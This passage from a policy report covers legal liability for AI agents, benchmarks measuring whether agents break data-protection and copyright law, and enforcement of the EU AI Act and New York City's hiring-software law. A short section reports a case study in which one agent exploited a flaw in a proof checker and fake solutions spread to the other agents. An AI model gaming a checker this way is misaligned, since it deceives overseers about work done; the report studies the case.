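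Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or wanted, but in Ayres and Balkin's view, present AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. A company could therefore escape liability by having a program do what would be illegal for an employee. They suggest two remedies, both familiar from existing law. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care.

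Ayres and Balkin apply this to *defamation*, the publication of false statements that damage someone's reputation. Under American law, a politician who sues a newspaper has to prove that it knew a story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule is demanding so that fear of lawsuits does not silence people. A language model does not fear lawsuits, so they see no reason to give it the same protection. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for the politician, they would treat the chatbot like a defectively designed product and ask whether its maker had taken reasonable care to test it and filter its output.

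O'Keefe and colleagues are less certain that AI agents lack intentions, but they too think the law doesn't have to settle the question. A court could look at the agent's instructions, its training and its written reasoning. Legislators could also define an offence for AI agents by the act alone, such as making a false statement to obtain someone's property. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise propose treating an agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the agent a legal person.

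The two proposals therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether holding people responsible is enough. It may be enough in the case of the hospital in Ghent, since a court can order the hospital to compensate the nurses. Compensation is a poor remedy in another of O'Keefe and colleagues' scenarios, in which a president secretly orders military agents to kill an election rival. The prison example supports duties on machines less strongly, because legislators could also help the prisoner by removing the state's immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest such a reform for the American federal government, alongside their main proposal.

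### What agents do when nobody mentions the law

Developers already tell their models to obey the law. OpenAI's published guidelines, for example, include a rule to comply with applicable laws. Two tests have examined whether agents follow the law during ordinary work.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave agents harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. For example, an agent might be asked to send a customer list to a marketing firm, and could include or leave out people who never consented. The researchers wrote 60 requests, expanded them to 600 variants and ran each ten times on seven models. They then compared the settings the agent chose for its tools with a list based on EU legislation.

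Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, acting lawfully in 55.3 per cent of the trials that counted. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 49.5 per cent, and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B came last with 38.1 per cent. The ranking means little, because even the confidence intervals of the best and worst models overlap slightly. Giving Gemini the relevant legal text and telling it to comply made almost no difference.

These rates cover only trials in which the agent used the necessary tool. The researchers discarded the rest, which left only about 30 per cent of trials in one category. They would have excluded an agent that stopped to ask whether the customers had consented, although a law-following agent should often stop.

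Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, tested 11 models on a narrower question. The agents had to choose a picture for a company's website, a T-shirt or a presentation to investors. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half belonged to a commercial photo library. The researchers had matched them so that they looked equally suitable, but an agent could check a picture's copyright status by opening its file information. They also gave the tasks to 176 people. Averaged over the three tasks, the shares of choices that infringed copyright were:

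| | Copyright not mentioned | Told to respect copyright | In a hurry and told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 66% |
| People | 36% | 2% | 48% |

An agent that picked at random would infringe half the time, so Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance when nobody mentioned copyright. If Claude always obeyed the file information when it read it and otherwise picked at random, its 38 per cent infringement rate would mean that it read the information about a quarter of the time. Its 11 per cent rate when told to respect copyright would mean that it read the information nearly four times in five.

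The agents' records support this rough picture. Hui and colleagues examined 100 infringing choices and found that in about 45 the agent never opened the file information. In about 25, the agent opened it but then assumed that the user already held the rights, or lost track of what it had read. In only about ten did the agent recognise the legal risk and put the user's wishes first. Most of these agents were careless rather than knowingly serving the user at the law's expense, and a duty to refuse illegal orders does little about legal problems that an agent never notices.

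In the last column, all seven proprietary models infringed less often when the user dismissed copyright than when nobody mentioned it, perhaps because the mention of copyright prompted them to check. The four models with downloadable weights infringed more often, and so did the people. Human employees are therefore not a very high standard of comparison, at least for small offences that nobody is likely to punish.

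All the models in both tests are outdated. Those in *EU-Agent-Bench* date from 2025 or earlier, and those in the copyright test came out between May 2024 and December 2025. In the copyright test, the newer OpenAI models did better than the older GPT-4o, so today's agents may well do even better. The rates are a reason to repeat the tests, but they don't show how often current agents break the law.

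Even a perfect benchmark score would not show that an AI agent can recognise a kind of legal question nobody had thought to test. A benchmark needs an answer key, so its designers choose situations in which they already know what the law requires. In the copyright test, every picture was either free to use or forbidden, and the researchers excluded cases where an exception might apply. At work, an agent may find a picture with no label, a licence that permits only some uses, or a statute that changed last week.

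### How cheating spreads among agents

Both tests also examined agents one at a time, whereas organisations increasingly use them in teams. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from real cases, including the attack on Hugging Face, that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each seems safe alone.

Cheating can spread quickly through a team of AI agents. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. A fake proof isn't necessarily illegal, but an agent that learns a way around the law could pass it on the same way. One case study cannot show how often cheating spreads like this.

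Other agents can also discourage cheating. In the same study, other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, although no human had told them to look. Someone with the power to stop the work still has to read such complaints.

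## Enforcement and compliance

Somebody with the power to act has to notice when a company or an AI agent breaks a legal duty. Otherwise, a company that cares only about money will ignore any rule that costs more to follow than to break. Suppose a company saves *S* by breaking a rule, its chance of being caught and punished is *p*, and the penalty is *F*. It complies if *pF* > *S*, so the authority has to catch and punish more than *S*/*F* of offenders.

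The penalties in these three examples come from real laws, but the savings, turnovers and dates of discovery are invented. New York City fines employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day if they use hiring software without the required bias audit. The AI Act's maximum fine for a large company that breaches the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized firm, like the one in Lyon, the maximum is whichever is lower.

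| | New York employer | Large EU provider | Firm in Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | Not relevant | €2 billion | €3 million |
| Saved by not complying | $40,000 | €1 million | €30,000 |
| Maximum penalty | $90,000 (60 days at $1,500) | €60 million | €90,000 |
| Chance of punishment needed | 44% | 1.7% | 33% |

A fine set as a share of turnover gives a large company a strong reason to comply even when it is unlikely to be caught, but gives a small company much less reason. Authorities will also seldom impose the maximum fine. If they usually imposed a tenth of it, the large provider would save money by complying only if it expected a chance of punishment above 17 per cent. The firm in Lyon would face a fine of €9,000, so it would save money by breaking the law even if it were certain to be caught.

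The result for New York depends on what counts as a violation, which the city's law does not specify. If each applicant counts as a separate violation and 50 apply every day, the penalty for 60 days rises to $4.5 million, and a 0.9 per cent chance of punishment is enough.

If nobody checks whether companies comply, a high maximum fine does little to deter those that weigh the fine against the chance of being caught. Many companies obey the law without making this calculation. Companies also fear bad publicity, lawsuits and orders to stop selling a product.

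### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, it also supervises a system built on one if the same company makes both. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. Each country also needs a *notifying authority* to approve and monitor the notified bodies that assess products. According to the European Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions and can fine them.

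A market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documentation and test data, and also the source code if it can't check compliance without it. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. It can also order measures against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

Articles 99 and 101 set these maximum fines:

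| Breach | Maximum for a large company, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a forbidden system (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaching most other duties concerning AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% |

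The authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and what the company did to repair the harm. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. If the hospital in Ghent is public, Belgium could spare it a fine that a private hospital would have to pay.

For general-purpose models, the AI Office can take increasingly severe steps:

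1. It requests documents and information. A company that refuses or gives a misleading answer can be fined for that alone, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out.
2. It evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
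3. It requires the provider to comply with the Act or, if the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
4. It restricts the model's availability in the EU, or has the provider withdraw or recall it.

The European Commission can impose a fine without going through all four steps, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Recall works well for a model that runs on the provider's own computers, because the provider can switch it off, but badly for one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

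### Authorities that don't exist yet

Member states had to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had designated both, twelve that had appointed one or announced a plan, and six that had appointed neither. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

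Belgium was one of the six. The Act lets the nurse in Ghent complain to a market surveillance authority, but Belgium had none in June. Italy, where the electrician's credit-scoring system comes from, had named its cybersecurity agency as its authority. France, which would have to inspect the CV program from Lyon, had only a legislative proposal. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a country that fails to appoint an authority, but these tend to take years.

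Countries have also organised enforcement differently. Cyprus gave all of it to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. A medicines agency already understands medical devices, so dividing the work uses expertise that a new AI agency would have to build. But each of the 15 bodies then needs people who can test a model, and someone has to decide which body handles a chatbot that gives both medical and financial advice.

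The EU AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit has to assess models from companies that employ thousands of people and release several new versions a year.

Enforcement of the EU's AI rules has produced few results so far. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews described as the first enforcement test of the rules, has not yet led to a decision. Uuk reports that member states discussed their experience with market surveillance and the banned practices at a meeting of the AI Board in November. Evidence from an authority that has enforced an AI law for several years has to come from elsewhere.

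### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. Employers that use certain software to select people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it shortlists 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 21/30, or 0.7. In American practice, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't stop it from using the software, though other discrimination laws may.

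*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

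These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

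The city had more power to investigate than the students did, but it did not use that power well. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same material.

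These are only possible violations, and one company may account for several. But all 32 companies had published something. If the city overlooked problems in public documents, it was unlikely to find the employers that had published nothing.

### Why so little came to light

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and references 30 per cent each therefore needs an audit. Another employer using the same program doesn't need one if it gives the score 33 per cent and the interview 34. Applicants can't see these weights, and recruiters might not follow them.

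Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Stopping may have protected applicants in the city from a biased program, or it may only have meant that biased recruiters judged them instead.

The law also gives employers a reason not to publish poor audit results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many of the programs on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. If it expects a 5 per cent chance of a suit that would cost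 it $2 million, publishing costs it another $100,000 on average. With the $40,000 audit, complying would cost $140,000, which is more than the $90,000 fine in the earlier example, so the employer would save money by not complying even if it were certain to be caught.

The city's reliance on complaints made detection even less likely. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the city received only two complaints about hiring software in the period that the state audited. Rejected applicants seldom know that a program scored them. The state's auditors also tested the city's information line, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one test caller who was told to take the complaint to the employer.

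If 1,000 employers were breaking the law, and each of the two complaints led to the maximum penalty for one violation a day for a year ($547,500), an employer's chance of punishment would be 0.2 per cent. Its expected penalty would be $1,095, which is less than almost any audit costs.

Sources disagree about whether the city had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The auditors' reading seems more likely to be correct, since nothing prevented the department from examining those 32 companies without a complaint. Either way, the department could have read published audits more carefully without special powers.

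The department needed expertise to judge possible violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" to employers. Lack of resources was only part of the problem. The auditors found that when the department judged possible violations, it had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped, or used its own enforcement workbook.

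Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed, but they need different remedies, and the employers' discretion may be the hardest to deal with. A city can repair a telephone line and hire a statistician, but if whether the law applies depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, the statistician still has to reconstruct the recruiter's reasoning. The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it treats a program that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

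### What New York has changed

The department agreed to carry out 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their software. However, it denied there was evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found.

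Since then, Zohran Mamdani has become mayor of New York, and Sam Levine has become the department's commissioner. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and competition agency. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division that can handle data-heavy investigations. The warning lists automated decisions among Levine's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring software.

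The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* also reports that Levine wants to rely on existing laws. This could help with hiring software, because an investigator using discrimination law doesn't have to prove that an employer gave a score more weight than an interview. The City Council has ordered a study of how such software affects employees, and a bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office for complaints about AI. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties, so its usefulness would depend on what the department did with its recommendations.

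These changes address complaints and expertise more than employers' discretion. It is also too early to tell whether more employers now comply. Repeating the Cornell search would be an easy first check, although a rise in published audits could mean either that more employers obey the law or that more use the software.

### Who may regulate AI in the United States

New York could write its own law because Congress has not passed a general one on AI. Since 2025, the federal government has tried to stop states from filling that gap. Its preferred method is *pre-emption*, in which a valid federal law overrides state law. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1.

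President Trump then tried to reach a similar result without Congress. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override such laws, except those on child safety and a few other subjects.

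An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. But a state may soften its law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its federal funding, so the order can have an effect even if the government never wins a case.

The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism. That law came closer to the AI Act's high-risk rules than any other state's. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Deployers would also have had to assess a system's effects and let people appeal its decisions. According to the order, the law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

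Colorado never applied that law. Its legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. In May Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, but keeps notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and the chance to have a person review those decisions. The governor had asked for changes when he signed the original in 2024, so federal pressure was probably not the only reason for replacing it.

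The federal government can also use older powers, such as the FTC's authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

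A subpoena forces a company to hand over information but does not establish that it did anything wrong. The FTC's general power is also limited as a deterrent because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it, so *F* in the earlier formula is small until the second offence.

The November 2026 elections made Congress less likely to pass a law that only blocks state AI laws. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump can still veto its bills, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a national AI law will probably need support from both parties. Until one passes, the state laws stay in force unless a court blocks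 them. The executive order doesn't need Congress's approval.

### One national rule or fifty state laws

The argument for a single rule is that a developer normally sells the same model in every state, so it may have to build it to suit the strictest one. If that state is California, its legislators decide what people in Texas can buy, although Texans can't vote them out. Complying with different laws also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If it costs $50,000 to comply with each state's law, a company that sells in 20 states pays $1 million. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company with $5 million a year, and 0.02 per cent for one with $5 billion.

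Defenders of state laws can reply that there is no national rule to replace them. Overriding them now would leave most of what they cover to general laws on consumer protection and discrimination. States can also learn from one another's mistakes. Anyone drafting a hiring law today can see from New York City what happens when employers decide whether they are covered, and a mistake in one city's law does less damage than the same mistake in a national law. States also have officials willing to enforce the law, as their suits against OpenAI show.

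The cost of complying with conflicting laws also depends on how much they differ. A developer can use much of the same paperwork to comply with the matching frontier model laws in California and New York State. Hiring laws vary more, but employers already deal with different state laws on wages, leave and discrimination.

Much of the disagreement is about what a federal law would contain. A federal *floor* would set a minimum and let states go further, while a *ceiling* would stop them. Someone who supports "one national rule" could want a ceiling with strict requirements, which could protect people in states that have no AI law, or one with hardly any requirements, which would take protection away from people who have it.

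One level of government can write a rule and another can enforce it. The EU has a single AI Act but leaves much of the enforcement to the member states. Congress could do the same by writing one rule for testing the most capable models and letting state attorneys general enforce it. National rules make the most sense for these models because the models and their dangers are the same everywhere. The case for national rules is weaker for AI used in hiring or housing, where states already have their own laws and offices and the harm depends more on local employers and landlords.

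### Checking what companies declare

Critics object that authorities get most of their information from the companies they regulate, whoever writes the rules. The firm in Lyon declares that its program meets the requirements, a developer declares how much computing power it used, and an employer in New York decides whether to report anything. The AI Act punishes false information, but an authority first has to find out that it is false. Companies can answer that they understand their systems best and that outside inspections may expose trade secrets or a model's weights. Those concerns are a reason to control inspectors' access, for example by having them work on the company's own computers, but not to do without inspectors.

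Several organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, have asked EU leaders in an open letter to have companies' figures verified. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them. Uuk reports that they also want the AI Office to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, and that they support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

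Independent auditors could do some of the checking, but New York's experience shows that they may not be very independent. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the company, yet the employer still chooses and pays them. Often neither the auditor nor the employer can see the software's training data or how it works, because the vendor keeps that information.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested a remedy for the conflict of interest at factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. An AI authority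 could copy the method, although a test of a hiring program is harder to repeat than a smoke measurement because the result depends on which applicants the auditor includes.

Authorities can also test some systems without asking the company for anything. An inspector could send the CV program 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether it ranks them differently. New York's state auditors did something similar when they tested the city's information line by calling it. Such tests can't show how much computing power went into a model, so an inspector needs records from the data centre for that.

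Random checks could also deter companies that expect nobody to look. If an authority tested 5 per cent of all CV programs each year and always recognised a breach, it would deter the large provider in the earlier example, for which a 1.7 per cent chance of the maximum fine is enough. It would not deter the firm in Lyon, for which the chance would have to be 33 per cent. But a small firm can lose far more from having its product taken off the market than from the fine. If the authority also withdrew the Lyon firm's program, and this cost the firm €600,000 in lost profit, the total penalty would be €690,000 and a 4.3 per cent chance would be enough to deter it.
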